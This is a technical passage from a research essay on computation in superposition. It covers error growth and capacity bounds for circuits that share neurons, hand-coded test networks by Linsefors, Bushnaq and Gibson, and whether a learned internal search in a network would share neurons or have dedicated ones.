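Suppose one circuit in the example is active, its values are around 1, and the circuits' weights neither enlarge nor shrink errors. Each of its five neurons in a block also serves 49 other circuits, so it shares a neuron with about 250 of the 10,000 circuits, or 2.5%. For each of these, one of the five copies now holds a wrong value, and the average is off by about 0.2. The other inactive circuits have no error. The mean squared error over all inactive circuits is 0.025 × 0.04 = 0.001, which equals d/D. With z active circuits, the typical size of this embedding-overlap error is

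√(zd/D),

or about 0.03 when z = 1. An active circuit receives the same kind of error from the other z − 1 active circuits.

More copies don't reduce this typical error, because they make each error smaller but sharing more frequent, and the two effects cancel. S matters in the worst case, where an inactive circuit shares a neuron with every active circuit and its error reaches about z/S. An error larger than the circuit tolerates can switch it on, so S has to be well above z.

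In the second layer, the errors start to flow back. The active circuit's neurons have to let its values through, but the same neurons also receive input from about 250 inactive circuits in each block. About 2.5% of those circuits, or six, have an error of 0.2 from the first layer. Each applies its own weights to its error and adds the result to one of the active circuit's five copies, which shifts the average by about 0.04. Six shifts with random signs add up to about √6 × 0.04, or 0.1. This is the propagation error. For T circuits in general, it is

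√T × √(d/D) × √(zd/D) = √(zTd²/D²).

This formula includes the number of stored circuits because switching a circuit off sets its values to 0 but leaves its weights in the matrix, so the network still applies those weights to whatever it reads from that circuit's neurons. Someone asked about the noise estimate in the 2024 version, having expected only the active circuits to count. The reply was that different circuits' directions overlap, so an inactive circuit's weights still pick up part of the active circuits' values.

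Even the simplest model of stored features, the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, has weights like these. It compresses a list of features and then recovers it. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers point out that the model in effect puts many one-layer circuits in superposition, each copying its input to its output. Because the features overlap, the combined matrix also connects one feature's input to another's output. The researchers call these connections interference weights. They think a complete mechanistic analysis of a network may depend on whether one can ignore them.

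Tolerance to noise keeps the errors of inactive circuits from building up. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits has a total below zero and outputs 0, which erases any errors that reach it. At each layer, the inactive circuits receive a fresh overlap error of about √(zd/D), but the old one is gone. Active circuits have no such protection, since their neurons have to pass continuous values on. From layer 2 on, every layer adds another propagation error. These errors are roughly independent, so their squares add, and the total at layer l is about

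√((l − 1)zTd²/D²).

Linsefors and Bushnaq also consider neurons that noise turns on or off at the wrong moment. They find that this adds nothing important, because their estimate for the other two errors already covers it.

These are the errors in the example with one active circuit, with all constant factors set to 1. The last column uses the growth factor √(Td/D), which is about 3.2 here.

| Layer | Inactive circuits | Active circuit | Active circuit without suppression |
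|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | about 1,000 |

Without suppression, the error is as large as the correct values by the fourth layer. With suppression, values are typically off by 0.3 after ten layers. The circuit is still usable if it can tolerate that much error, but a circuit that has to choose between two close scores could not.

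### How many circuits fit

For the average error to stay small, zTd²/D² has to be well below 1, which limits T to a small fraction of D²/(zd²). Linsefors and Bushnaq also want the error to be small for every active circuit on every allowed input. There are about Tᶻ ways to choose the active circuits (fewer by a factor that doesn't matter here). The largest of n random errors with a normal distribution is about √(2 log n) times their standard deviation. Log n is about z log T, so the requirement becomes stricter by a factor of about z log T. Up to logarithmic factors, the maximum number of circuits is of order

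D²/(z²d²).

The calculation treats the errors as normally distributed and nearly independent across inputs. Linsefors and Bushnaq acknowledge that the errors can't be fully independent, because the circuits keep the same neurons on every input. They expect the correlations to matter little when z is much smaller than T.

The limit on the number of copies leads to nearly the same formula without assuming normal distributions. Since no two circuits can have the same pair of neurons in a block, S can be at most about D/(d√T). S must also be well above z, so that overlaps can't switch on inactive circuits. Both conditions can hold only if T is well below D²/(z²d²).

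In the example, the formula gives a limit of a million circuits when one is active at a time, compared with 1,000 without sharing. But the computation fails at that limit, because the typical error at the second layer would be about 1, as large as the correct values. At 10,000 circuits, 1% of the limit, the typical error is 0.1, but the largest error across the 10,000 possible choices of active circuit would be about 0.43.

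The saving also disappears quickly as more circuits become active. The formula gives 10,000 circuits with ten active but only 1,000 with about 32 active, and 1,000 would fit without any sharing. The worst-case formula gives a saving only while z is below √(D/d), a much stricter condition than the first assumption.

The capacity formula also leaves out depth. The squared error of an active circuit is proportional to (l − 1)T, so at the same error, doubling the number of steps in each circuit cuts the number of circuits that fit to about half. The correction layers of Hänni and colleagues could remove the accumulated error, but only from values in a discrete set.

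The formula means that the circuits together can't have more weights than the network that contains them, since T circuits have Td² weights per layer and the large network has D². Linsefors and Bushnaq find this plausible because the weights limit how much information a network can store. Adler and Shavit's bound uses a similar count.

Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that a layer that only has to store the circuits' values can hold up to about (1/d) × e^(D/(8zd)) circuits, or around 10⁵³ in the example with one active circuit. The estimate uses the noise calculation in *Some costs of superposition*, which cautions that superposition doesn't let a network hold more information and that the network has to compensate for the extra directions in some other way.

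### Why each circuit uses few neurons

A neuron that lets an active circuit's values through also lets through errors from every other circuit that shares it. In the example, one active circuit opens 50 neurons, or 0.5% of the layer. Errors can pass from one inactive circuit to another only through these open neurons. This reduces the growth factor for errors among inactive circuits from √10, about 3.2, to √(10 × 0.005), about 0.22, so these errors die out. Linsefors and Bushnaq's formula gives 0.1 because it assumes an open neuron lets through only 1/S of the error, but the errors die out at either value. If the active circuits opened about 10% of the neurons, the factor would reach 1 and the errors would no longer die out. Twenty active circuits would open that many, as would fewer circuits that each used more neurons.

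Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that almost any method of computing in superposition over several layers will need circuits that use only a small fraction of the neurons. Some preliminary training runs by Linsefors also suggest this.

The prediction concerns how many neurons each circuit uses, not how many are active. In GPT-2, about 20% of the neurons in these layers are active at a time, far more than in the construction. Linsefors and Bushnaq explain that a network can also suppress noise with neurons that are on. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0, where both neurons are off, and above 1, where both are on, so a small error in x doesn't change the output in either region. A network that used such pairs in place of single neurons could have many neurons active while each circuit still used only a few.

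A transformer might be able to suppress noise in another way, through layer norm or softmax, but Linsefors and Bushnaq haven't investigated either. Layer norm rescales an activation vector to a standard size, and softmax turns a list of scores into proportions in which the highest scores dominate. They state that the results extend to networks with a residual stream if the embedding is different from the 2024 one, but give no details. The calculation also doesn't cover attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text.

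The prediction is hard to test in a network with only one layer of computation. Such a network can place its inputs anywhere, as the construction does in its first layer, and the propagation error appears only in the second layer, so training doesn't have to suppress it. Elhage and colleagues' experiment with networks trained to compute absolute values has this limitation, since only one layer was in superposition. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest adding noise to the inputs of a one-layer network to imitate the conditions deeper in a larger one.

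### Circuits that switch on by mistake, and circuits that interact

In a comment on the sequel, Alex Gibson objects that the capacity of order D²/d² depends on noise never switching on an inactive circuit. The sequel's hand-coded networks violate this assumption when the errors become large. A circuit that switches on by mistake lets more noise through its neurons, and that noise can switch on further circuits. Gibson asks what capacity remains if the network must be designed to prevent this.

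The reply is that circuits switch on by mistake only when errors are large enough, and that networks with large enough D, T and S should be able to avoid such errors. The limit on copies partly supports this. If T stays at a fixed small fraction of D²/(z²d²) as the network grows, the largest possible S keeps z/S at a fixed small value, so overlap alone can't switch on a circuit that tolerates an error of that size. But the proof doesn't show how to assign neurons to reach the limit, and the propagation error still adds to the noise.

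Gibson also suggests using more neurons for the on-indicators, or recording early on which circuits are active, before noise accumulates, and preserving that record through the layers. Language models seem to do something similar. Their features for whether they recognise a person or thing control whether they look up facts about it. According to the reply, copying the on-indicators forward would work in the hand-coded networks, where the framework assumes for convenience that the same circuits are active at every layer. But in a real network, which circuits the later layers need will probably depend on what the earlier layers compute, so the network can't record the whole list at the start.

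Circuits that use one another's results raise a related problem. Bushnaq and Mendel thought that their framework would allow later circuits to take the outputs of earlier ones as inputs. An example in the discussion of their post came from the image-recognition network InceptionV1, where a detector for dogs facing left and another for dogs facing right both feed a detector for dogs facing either way. The three are active on different sets of images, so they can't be treated as one deeper circuit that is either on or off. Linsefors and Bushnaq are more cautious, warning that their capacity result may not extend straightforwardly to circuits that interact. The weights then have to specify the connections between circuits as well as the circuits themselves, and the error terms cover only circuits that run side by side.

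## Hand-coded networks that test the proofs

Linsefors and Bushnaq followed the proof with a network whose weights they set by hand to check their error estimates, and reported the results in *Rotations in Superposition* (2025). Alex Gibson, who had questioned their capacity formula, designed a different network that makes no errors but can run only one circuit at a time.

### Repeated rotations

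At every layer, each circuit in the test rotates a point in the plane by a fixed angle, chosen at random for that circuit. The points start at distance 1 from the origin. A circuit with an angle of 40 degrees, for example, should have turned its point by 200 degrees after five rotations.

Plain rotations break one of the construction's rules, which is that an inactive circuit must ignore small errors. An inactive circuit's point is (0, 0). If noise moves it to (0.1, 0), a rotation passes on an error of the same size. The circuits therefore rotate their points only when an on-indicator, α, is 1. They compute each new coordinate as

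ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α,

where r is the coordinate that an ordinary rotation would give. If α = 1, this is ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which equals r because r is never below −1. If α = 0, it is ReLU(r − 1), which is 0 for every r up to 1, so small errors disappear.

The on-indicator also has to survive noise from layer to layer. A single neuron could pass it on as ReLU(2α − 1), but this doubles any error in an active circuit's indicator, turning 0.9 into 0.8 and then 0.6. Two neurons can instead compute

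ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

which is 0 for every α up to 0.25 and 1 from 0.75 upwards. (The main text of *Rotations in Superposition* has these two terms the wrong way round, but the weights in its appendix are right.) Each circuit has four neurons per layer, two for the point and two for the indicator.

All the circuits use the same weights for their on-indicators, so their weights are correlated, which the original construction did not allow. Errors from different circuits would tend to add up instead of partly cancelling. To prevent this, the repaired version splits each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and the circuit's deviation from that average. The deviations go into the large network as before. A separate matrix carries the average, with small negative entries that make the interference between circuits zero on average.

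The main test used 557 circuits in layers of 1,000 neurons. Without sharing, the circuits would need 2,228 neurons per layer. Each circuit neuron had six copies, so each neuron in the large network was shared by about 13 circuits. The allocation procedure could not fit more than 557 circuits, although the rule that no two circuits may share a pair of neurons would in principle allow up to 2,075.

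### Measured against predicted error

A circuit's error is the distance between its correct point and the point read from the network. Always guessing (0, 0) would give an error of 1, so a circuit with a larger error is useless. The tests ran every circuit alone, then 55,700 random pairs and 55,700 random triples. The predictions in this table come from putting the network's sizes into the error formula in *Rotations in Superposition*.

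| Active circuits | Predicted mean squared error, rotations 1 to 5 | Rotations for which the average circuit beat the guess | Rotations for which every circuit beat the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.03, 0.14, 0.25, 0.36, 0.47 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.07, 0.28, 0.49, 0.70, 0.91 | 3 | 0 |

According to the formula, the average circuit should have stayed better than the guess for all five rotations in every row. With one active circuit, the typical error after five rotations should have been about 0.17, but by then the average circuit was no better than the guess. The predictions were good while errors were small, but from about the third layer on, errors grew much faster than the formula's steady rate.

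The likely cause is that noise switched on inactive circuits, the failure behind Gibson's objection. The network's step function removes errors only up to 0.25. When one circuit is active, about 74 of the others share a neuron with it. One of the six copies of each one's on-indicator is then wrong, so the indicator reads about 0.17 instead of 0. When two circuits are active, an inactive circuit that shares a different neuron with each of them reads 0.33, which is too large for the step function to remove. *Rotations in Superposition* calls the resulting chain reaction a "seizure" and traces its start to the on-indicators of inactive circuits.

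A network designed only for rotations could be more efficient than this general method. Linsefors and her colleagues tried one and got similar results, with the average error smaller by a constant factor. They think error-correction layers could keep the computation stable for many more steps. Such layers would work for the points themselves only if the angles came from a fixed set.

This test is the closest of the hand-coded tests to a serial procedure, because each rotation needs the result of the one before. But no circuit in it generates, scores or discards candidates, and the input determines from the start which circuits will run. The test therefore measures how long shared neurons can preserve a continuous value, but doesn't show what happens when a network has to compare several such values and act on the comparison.

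### How wide a network has to be

In a reply to Gibson, the framework's designers wrote that it does work when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004, where D is the width of the large network, d the width of each circuit and T the number of circuits. They added that this leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

The condition allows at most 0.004 × (D/d)² circuits, while D/d circuits would fit without any sharing. Sharing neurons therefore allows more circuits only when D/d exceeds 250. The test network, with 1,000 neurons and circuits of width 4, has a D/d of 250, so it could have run 250 circuits reliably, the same number as without sharing. The test used 557 circuits, so T(d/D)² was 0.009, more than twice the 0.004 threshold.

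Once D/d exceeds 250, the gain grows in proportion to it. A layer of 10,000 neurons could hold 25,000 circuits of width 4, ten times as many as without sharing. For circuits of width 100, sharing would begin to help only above 25,000 neurons, and a tenfold gain would take 250,000. These figures assume that the threshold stays the same for larger networks and other circuits, which nobody has tested. The threshold comes from plots for one kind of circuit with at most three active at a time. A factor of log T in the theory would slowly raise it, while circuits that tolerate noise better might lower it.

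The difficulty of fitting even twice as many circuits as D/d made the designers doubt that language models contain many more independent circuits than neurons. For example, looking up the Eiffel Tower's city and looking up France's capital both give the answer "Paris", so a model could use the same neurons to produce it instead of a separate circuit for each fact. Bushnaq also reports very early results from splitting the weights of models such as GPT-2 small into independent components, and he rarely finds more components than a layer has neurons. If this is right, the neurons in a language model might often serve several tasks because the tasks share a step, which requires no superposition of circuits.

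### An exact network with one active circuit

Gibson's design, described in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, divides each layer into blocks as wide as one circuit, so a layer of 1,024 neurons has 128 blocks of eight. Every circuit gets an ordered pair of blocks, and there are 128 × 128 = 16,384 such pairs. The values of circuit (5, 90), for example, start in block 5, move to block 90 at the next layer, and keep alternating between the two.

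The weights between two layers contain a separate 8 × 8 table for each pair of blocks. At the first step, only circuit (5, 90) uses the table from block 5 to block 90. Circuits in this design therefore share neurons but not the weights in these tables. Extra neurons carry labels for the two blocks. The destination's label sends a large negative input to every other block, which sets them to zero. The starting block's label supplies the circuit's biases. Since only block 5 held values, block 90 receives exactly what the small circuit would have computed on its own.

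Gibson first used one extra neuron per block for each label, which makes the layer 1,280 neurons wide. Seven binary digits are enough for the destination's label, because each block can count the digits that differ from its own code and switch off unless the count is zero. That reduces the width to 1,159. The starting block still needs its full label, since seven digits can't specify 128 independent sets of biases. The design uses two more layers than the circuits, to load the input and unload the output.

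Gibson tested the 1,280-neuron version with 16,384 random circuits of width 8, which would need 131,072 neurons without sharing. He tested only one layer, but the output has the same format as the input, so further layers can repeat the step. This argument is reasonable because the scheme is exact, so there is no error to accumulate.

The design fails as soon as two circuits are active. Suppose circuits (5, 90) and (7, 30) run together. Blocks 5 and 7 both hold values, so block 90 also receives the values from block 7, multiplied by the weights of a third circuit, (7, 90). This error can be as large as the correct values. Gibson acknowledges that the construction doesn't directly extend to more than one active circuit.

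Gibson later doubted the problem itself. If the designer can choose how each circuit's input enters the network, the input could include a code for the circuit's weights. The network would then need only one general emulator to run whatever circuit it receives, and the number of circuits would no longer depend on the network's width. Gibson calls this silly, because a real network would have to store those weights somewhere. His block design relies on a milder form of this help from the input, which already contains labels that identify the circuit to run.

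### Small errors or rare failures

Gibson distrusts any scheme that allows noise in the intermediate layers, because neural networks can greatly magnify small changes in their inputs, and a formula for very large networks hides the amount of magnification in a constant factor. The rotation results give this concern some support, especially since rotations are a favourable case. They preserve length, so an error in an active circuit doesn't grow unless new noise is added.

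| | Repeated rotations | Gibson's blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits tested | 557 of width 4 | 16,384 of width 8 |
| Neurons per layer, with and without sharing | 1,000 and 2,228 | 1,280 and 131,072 |
| Active circuits | 1 to 3 tested, more in theory | exactly 1 |
| Error | grows from layer to layer | none |
| Depth tested | 5 rotations | 1 layer |

Gibson prefers schemes that are exactly right with high probability and fail completely otherwise. Whether such a scheme is better than a noisy one depends on how failures are counted. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a single layer that reads the AND of every pair of features from one stored vector. They prove that when very few features are active, making every output correct with high probability takes only half as many dimensions as making the expected number of errors approach zero. Errors cluster because one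 badly misread feature can spoil many of the ANDs that use it, so a layer can be perfect on almost every input and still have a high average number of errors. Their result concerns the size of the stored vector, since each AND has its own output neuron.

### Whether training finds such weights

A hand-coded network proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, and training may solve the same task in another way. The first name-matching network in *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* has six neurons for eight athletes. Each neuron fires when both names belong to its own group of four athletes, and a pair of names counts as famous only if three neurons fire. In a trained network of the same size, a couple of neurons worked this way. Others unexpectedly formed pairs that used the cancelling scores of the Babe Ruth example.

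They then found that two neurons with cancelling scores could do the whole task. Training reliably reached this solution only with a special starting point or other help. But when they disturbed the solved network's weights by about 10%, further training restored the solution, so a solution can be stable and still be hard to find.

Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes a closer match between the designed network and the trained one. The task is to give equal probability to a few chosen tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary much larger than the width of the network. In his design, each token has a random set of neurons. The network marks every neuron in the chosen tokens' sets, then selects every token whose set is fully marked. It selects a wrong token only when the chosen tokens' sets together cover that token's whole set.

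A one-layer network that Gibson trained on the task developed similar sets, with the same pattern in its input and output weights. It also made the same rare kind of mistake, adding a token that didn't belong while keeping the right ones. He can't yet fully explain how the trained network gets so close to equal probabilities.

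## What the bounds imply for an always-active, serial search

The calculations below apply the formulas from the proofs to a search that is active on every input. They are inferences, not proven results about search, and they omit constant and logarithmic factors. Comparisons between two designs are fairly reliable because the missing factors mostly cancel, but the error sizes are rough estimates.

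The example is a network with 16,000 neurons per layer that runs 4,000 circuits of width 16, with four active on any one input. If the circuits didn't share neurons, they would need 64,000 per layer. T(d/D)² is 0.004, which is at the edge of the range where the framework tested in *Rotations in Superposition* works in practice. The network must also run a search, treated for now as one more circuit of width 16.

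### What sharing would cost the other circuits

If the search shares neurons with the other circuits, five circuits are active on every input instead of four, and the worst-case capacity, D²/(z²d²), falls by 36%, from 62,500 circuits to 40,000. If the search gets 16 neurons of its own, the other circuits have 15,984 neurons left, and still only four are active at a time. Their capacity is 62,375, or 99.8% of the original 62,500.

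In general, sharing leaves the other circuits (z/(z + 1))² of their capacity, and reserving leaves them (1 − d/D)². Reserving is better whenever z + 1 is below D/d, which is 1,000 here, and the construction already assumes that it is. Sharing saves neurons that would otherwise be idle most of the time, but an always-active search uses its neurons constantly.

A real search would probably be wider than 16 neurons. A search of width 160 adds about as much activity to the layer as ten ordinary circuits active at once, so it raises z from 4 to 14. The table shows the capacity left for other circuits, as a percentage of their capacity without the search.

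| Width of the search | Shared, worst-case formula | Shared, average-error formula | Reserved, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64% | 80% | 99.8% |
| 160 | 8% | 29% | 98% |
| 1,600 | 0.15% | 4% | 81% |

The average-error formula is less strict because the capacity it gives, D²/(zd²), is only inversely proportional to z. It also covers a search that is sometimes off, since z can be the average number of active circuits. A search that is active on a fraction p of inputs raises this average from 4 to 4 + p, which reduces capacity by about p/4. Reserving 16 neurons for the search reduces capacity by 0.2%. Sharing neurons is therefore better only if the search is active on less than 0.8% of inputs, compared with 0.1% for the average circuit in the example.

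The break-even point is about 2zd/D, or twice the fraction of the layer that the active circuits would fill without sharing. It doesn't depend on how wide the search is. The worst-case formula is stricter, because it uses the largest number of circuits ever active together. Even a rare search carries the full 36% penalty if it can run while four other circuits are active.

The extra active circuit can also create more error than the step function in the rotation network can remove. Two circuits may share at most one neuron per block, which in this example limits each value to 16 copies. An inactive circuit that shares a neuron with each of the four active ones then has an error of up to 4/16, or 0.25, the most the step function can remove. With five active circuits, the error can reach 0.31, and some of it gets through. By the same formulas, about four of the 4,000 circuits would be in this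 position on any one input. A steeper step function would remove the larger error, so this isn't a hard limit, but leaks of this kind set off the chain reaction in the rotation test.

Boolean circuits show the same pattern. In Hänni and colleagues' design, a circuit with a million values needs about 90,000 neurons if at most three values are 1 at a time. If the circuit also contains a search with 20 values, ten of which are 1 on every input, the limit on active values rises from 3 to 13. The formula then gives 1.69 million neurons, more than the circuit would need without sharing. If the search has its own 20 neurons instead, the total stays at about 90,000. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the width includes a factor of v × 2^v for v active inputs, so each input that is always on more than doubles the width. Both formulas describe particular designs, and a better design might tolerate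 a few permanently active values.

These comparisons matter less for a network with spare capacity. It loses nothing by sharing neurons, so training would put little pressure on it to separate the search. Even a search with its own neurons has to read its inputs from the rest of the network and write its results back. If it wrote every intermediate result into the shared neurons, it would disturb the other circuits there nearly as much as if it ran in them. Reserving neurons therefore helps most when the search does a lot of computation internally and writes out only its final result.

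### How many steps the noise allows

If the search shares neurons, the typical error in its values at layer l is √((l − 1)zTd²/D²), which is √(0.02(l − 1)) with five circuits active. The error is 0.14 at layer 2, about 0.5 near layer 13, and 1 near layer 51, where it is as large as the correct values. The search also increases the other circuits' errors, which would take about 25% more layers to reach the same sizes if the search did not share their neurons.

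These figures are probably optimistic. In the rotation test, errors followed the formula only while they were small and then grew much faster. The formula also assumes that an active circuit doesn't enlarge its own errors, but a search has to enlarge small differences to pick the better of two close candidates.

A search in its own neurons would have only the errors that come in with its inputs, which is another advantage of reserving neurons for it. But the number of steps doesn't rule out sharing neurons if the network corrects errors along the way. Hänni and colleagues' correction layers keep errors at a fixed level through very deep circuits, and Adler and Shavit can chain their layers because the outputs are exact.

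In the example, the network would have to clean its values often. Suppose each value should be 0 or 1, the network separates them with a cut-off at one half, and the errors are normally distributed. The network then misreads about 0.02% of values after one noisy layer, 0.6% after two, and 4% after four. A search that holds 16 such values and cleans them after each of 20 steps makes 320 readings, and about 6% of its runs contain at least one mistake. With cleaning after every step, a 50-layer network would have room for about 25 steps.

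### Scores and choices

Cleaning works only on values from a discrete set, whereas the scores that a search compares usually come in degrees.

Suppose two candidates have scores of 0.5 and 0 at layer 2, each with an independent error of typical size 0.14. The difference between the scores has a typical error of 0.2, so the search picks the better candidate about 99% of the time. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.5, it picks the better one only about 60% of the time. By layer 13, without any cleaning, it picks the better candidate only about 75% of the time even when the scores differ by 0.5.

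Graded scores can be rounded, but only to values that are far enough apart. The distance between neighbouring values has to be about six times the typical error for the error to stay below half that distance on all but about one reading in 400. In the example, that distance is 0.85, so a score between 0 and 1 has room for only two values, such as "good" and "bad".

Twelve values would require an error about ten times smaller. Since the error is proportional to 1/D, the layer would need 160,000 neurons, but a layer of that size could give all 4,000 circuits their own neurons. A more efficient method is to encode a score in several on-off values, such as binary digits or a series of values that indicate whether the score is above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on. The network can clean each of these separately. This method requires more active values on every input, and extra layers if the network has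 to compare binary numbers.

A search may not need to keep its scores for long, though. Once it has chosen a candidate, it can discard the scores and keep only the discrete choice. If every round starts from a cleaned list of candidates and computes fresh scores in three noisy layers, the scores have a typical error of about 0.25 when the search compares them, in the first round or the twentieth. In this respect, a search seems better suited to shared neurons than the repeated rotations, which had to carry one continuous value through every layer.

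Cleaning can't repair a wrong choice, because a second-best path, once chosen, is a valid value and doesn't look like noise. Errors in such a search would show up as occasional bad decisions, which matter little when the scores are nearly tied but a great deal when an early mistake commits the search to a dead end. A search that keeps several candidates in each round could recover from some of these mistakes, but it would need more activity in the shared neurons.

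### A fresh copy at every layer

A feedforward network passes information through each layer once, so it needs a separate copy of the search step at every depth where that step runs. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that this makes a clean search an inefficient use of space. Superposition lets a network do many things at once, so a network that uses its space well would, according to the essay, perform several steps together or rely on highly compressed heuristics, even if these fail in some unusual cases.

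A commenter objects that the argument contradicts itself, because if superposition lets a network do so much at once, the network has room for a copy of the search step in every layer, especially if it uses this capacity for a general search that reduces its loss on many tasks. The response is that the network would still be running copies of the same layer, and that using the space for something else is probably more efficient, though this is a very uncertain intuition.

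This exchange appears to be the most direct discussion of whether a search would have its own capacity. Neither side offers a calculation, and the comment doesn't specify whether the search would have separate neurons or only a share of the weights. The comment is compatible with the figures above, in which the other circuits share neurons with one another and leave enough neurons for a search that shares none.

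The figures also suggest that the capacity each copy uses depends on the search's width. A search of width 16 uses 0.1% of the neurons in each layer it occupies. That fraction is the same for two copies as for fifty, since each layer has its own 16,000 neurons. At a width of 1,600, each copy would take a tenth of its layer's neurons and nearly a fifth of the other circuits' capacity. The objection to copying is therefore much stronger for a search with a large evaluation function.

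A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so it needs only one copy of them. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* accepts that more recurrence would change its argument, but it doesn't discuss a drawback of recurrence for a search in shared neurons. The construction for feedforward networks reshuffles the neurons at every layer so that a circuit shares neurons with different circuits from layer to layer. A network that reuses its weights can't do this, so a search would share neurons with the same circuits at every step.

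Errors from the same neighbours may repeat instead of partly cancelling. If they repeated exactly, the total error would grow by 0.14 at each step, reaching 0.5 after three or four steps and 1 after seven. If they varied independently, it would reach those levels after about 12 and 50 steps. The real growth would probably fall between these two cases, because the neighbours' activity changes over time. Recurrence therefore needs fewer weights but makes frequent cleaning, or separate neurons, more important.

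Language models have a different kind of loop, in which they produce one token at a time and read each token back before producing the next. A search could therefore spread its steps over many tokens and use the same layers for every step. Choosing a single token also discards the small errors in the computation that led to it. The essay *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* treats passing information through tokens as a severe bottleneck, since each token carries only about ten bits. Commenters object that the model can also attend to the activations it computed at earlier positions, which hold far more information. Those activations haven't been rounded, so any noise in them carries over into later steps.

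### A search made of many parts

The strongest case for sharing neurons is that a search might consist of many small subroutines rather than one circuit. For example, one subroutine might extend a path along a wall and another might recognise a trapped piece. Each subroutine would be active only rarely, even though some part of the search would be active on every input.

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* similarly proposes that language models contain a huge number of short circuits, computed in superposition, that correct errors and can take one another's outputs as inputs. The essay uses this picture to explain how models can be capable without behaving like determined optimizers. A commenter agrees that the circuits are probably short but disputes the conclusion, arguing that each output determines which circuit runs next and that a large enough system of this kind could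 behave very much like an agent. If so, a model could carry out something like a search without a separate circuit for it.

The same commenter thinks the essay wildly overestimates how much computation in superposition is possible. The difficulty is fitting the circuits into the weights, not the information into the neurons. The essay's guess, which it calls extremely speculative, is that a model with a trillion parameters stores fewer than a quadrillion circuits. That upper bound works out to a thousand circuits per weight, far above the theoretical limit of about one.

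Even so, the formulas favour sharing when a search has enough subroutines. Suppose each has width 16 and exactly one is active at a time. If the subroutines share neurons with the other circuits, the worst-case capacity for those circuits falls to 64%, however many subroutines there are, as long as the subroutines don't fill that capacity themselves. If each subroutine has its own neurons, 200 of them take up a fifth of the layer, which also leaves 64%, so sharing is better beyond about 200 subroutines. With the average-error formula, the break-even point is about 106.

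A third option, better than either of the others in this example, is for the subroutines to share neurons with one another but not with the rest of the network. Because only one subroutine is active at a time, they meet the condition for Gibson's exact design in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, in which each circuit alternates between two blocks of neurons. Fifteen blocks of 16 neurons form 225 ordered pairs, enough for 200 subroutines. With two label neurons per block, the whole search would take 270 neurons, run without interference, and leave the other circuits about 97% of their capacity.

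This search as a whole would have dedicated capacity, but no single subroutine would have its own neurons. An important gap in the design is that it takes the label of the circuit to run from the input, whereas a search would have to compute the label of the next subroutine from the result of the last. The design also fails when two subroutines run at the same time, so a search that evaluates several candidates at once would need a separate set of blocks for each candidate or a different design.

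Choosing the next subroutine is a problem for ordinary sharing too, because a search that decides at each step what to do next violates the framework's assumption that the same circuits are active at every layer. A small error in the value that triggers a subroutine could start the wrong one or several at once, and the capacity formulas don't include the resources needed to prevent this.

### Switching the search on and off

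A network might also contain one general search and use a gate to run it only when needed. The on-indicators in the rotation network are gates of this kind. A gate can be far simpler than what it controls. Gibson mentions in the discussion of *Rotations in Superposition* that in GPT-2 small, a single first-layer neuron gates the lookup of facts about known people and things. He adds that by the end of its first attention layer, the model already has a rough summary of the preceding text, including its subject and style, which could be enough to switch off many irrelevant circuits.

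A gated search changes the calculation only if it is off nearly all the time. By the average-error formula, the network in the example should reserve neurons for a search that runs on 10% of inputs, or even 1%. A maze-solving network that searches only in hard positions would probably still be above the break-even point. A general language model that uses a particular search only for chess problems might be far below it, because chess makes up a tiny part of its text.

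The gate has to work on every input, so it would be an always-active circuit even if the search behind it were rare. The argument for reserving neurons would then apply to the gate, but very few would be needed, since the on-indicator in the rotation network takes only two.

No theorem rules out sharing, but that isn't a reason to prefer it to giving the search its own neurons. Adler and Shavit's lower bound sets no minimum size for a single search procedure, so a search could be small enough to leave ample room for everything else in shared neurons. But a search that small would also need few neurons of its own. In the worst-case comparison, the same option is better for any search width up to nearly the width of the layer.

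Some sharing might also happen without superposition, as with the facts that have "Paris" as their answer. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* expects networks to have generally useful circuits for prediction and problem-solving that many other parts use. In a chess network, for example, a circuit that detects an attack on the queen could serve both a search and a simple rule to move the queen away. If an experiment showed the search and a heuristic using the same neurons, researchers would have to rule out a shared circuit of this kind before counting the overlap as computation in superposition.

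### Whether a search would run on every input

All these comparisons depend on how often a search is active, and there are reasons to doubt that it would be active on every input. For one, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that a search is a poor use of a fixed amount of computation. Its example limits are 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

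The essay argues that human-designed searches are a poor guide to what gradient descent produces. Programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and understand, and computing time is usually cheaper than a programmer's time. Gradient descent favors short programs weakly or not at all, so it may produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics. Another commenter on the essay expects a mixture, in which the network learns many heuristics about what usually works and uses them to search more efficiently.

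John Wentworth counts any general method of problem solving as search, and argues that the better methods spend little time enumerating candidates. People mostly work on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Search in this broad sense is more likely to be active on almost every input, since nearly everything a network does could count as solving a problem. But it may also call on different subroutines for different problems, which makes it less likely to be a single circuit and weakens the case that it needs its own neurons.

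*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that trained networks will combine heuristics with fragments of search. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search a tree of possible moves and relies on heuristics shaped by years of such searches. Similarly, a network might evaluate a few possibilities at one layer, skip several steps that it has learned to predict, and finish with a rule of thumb. Each fragment could be active on a different set of inputs.

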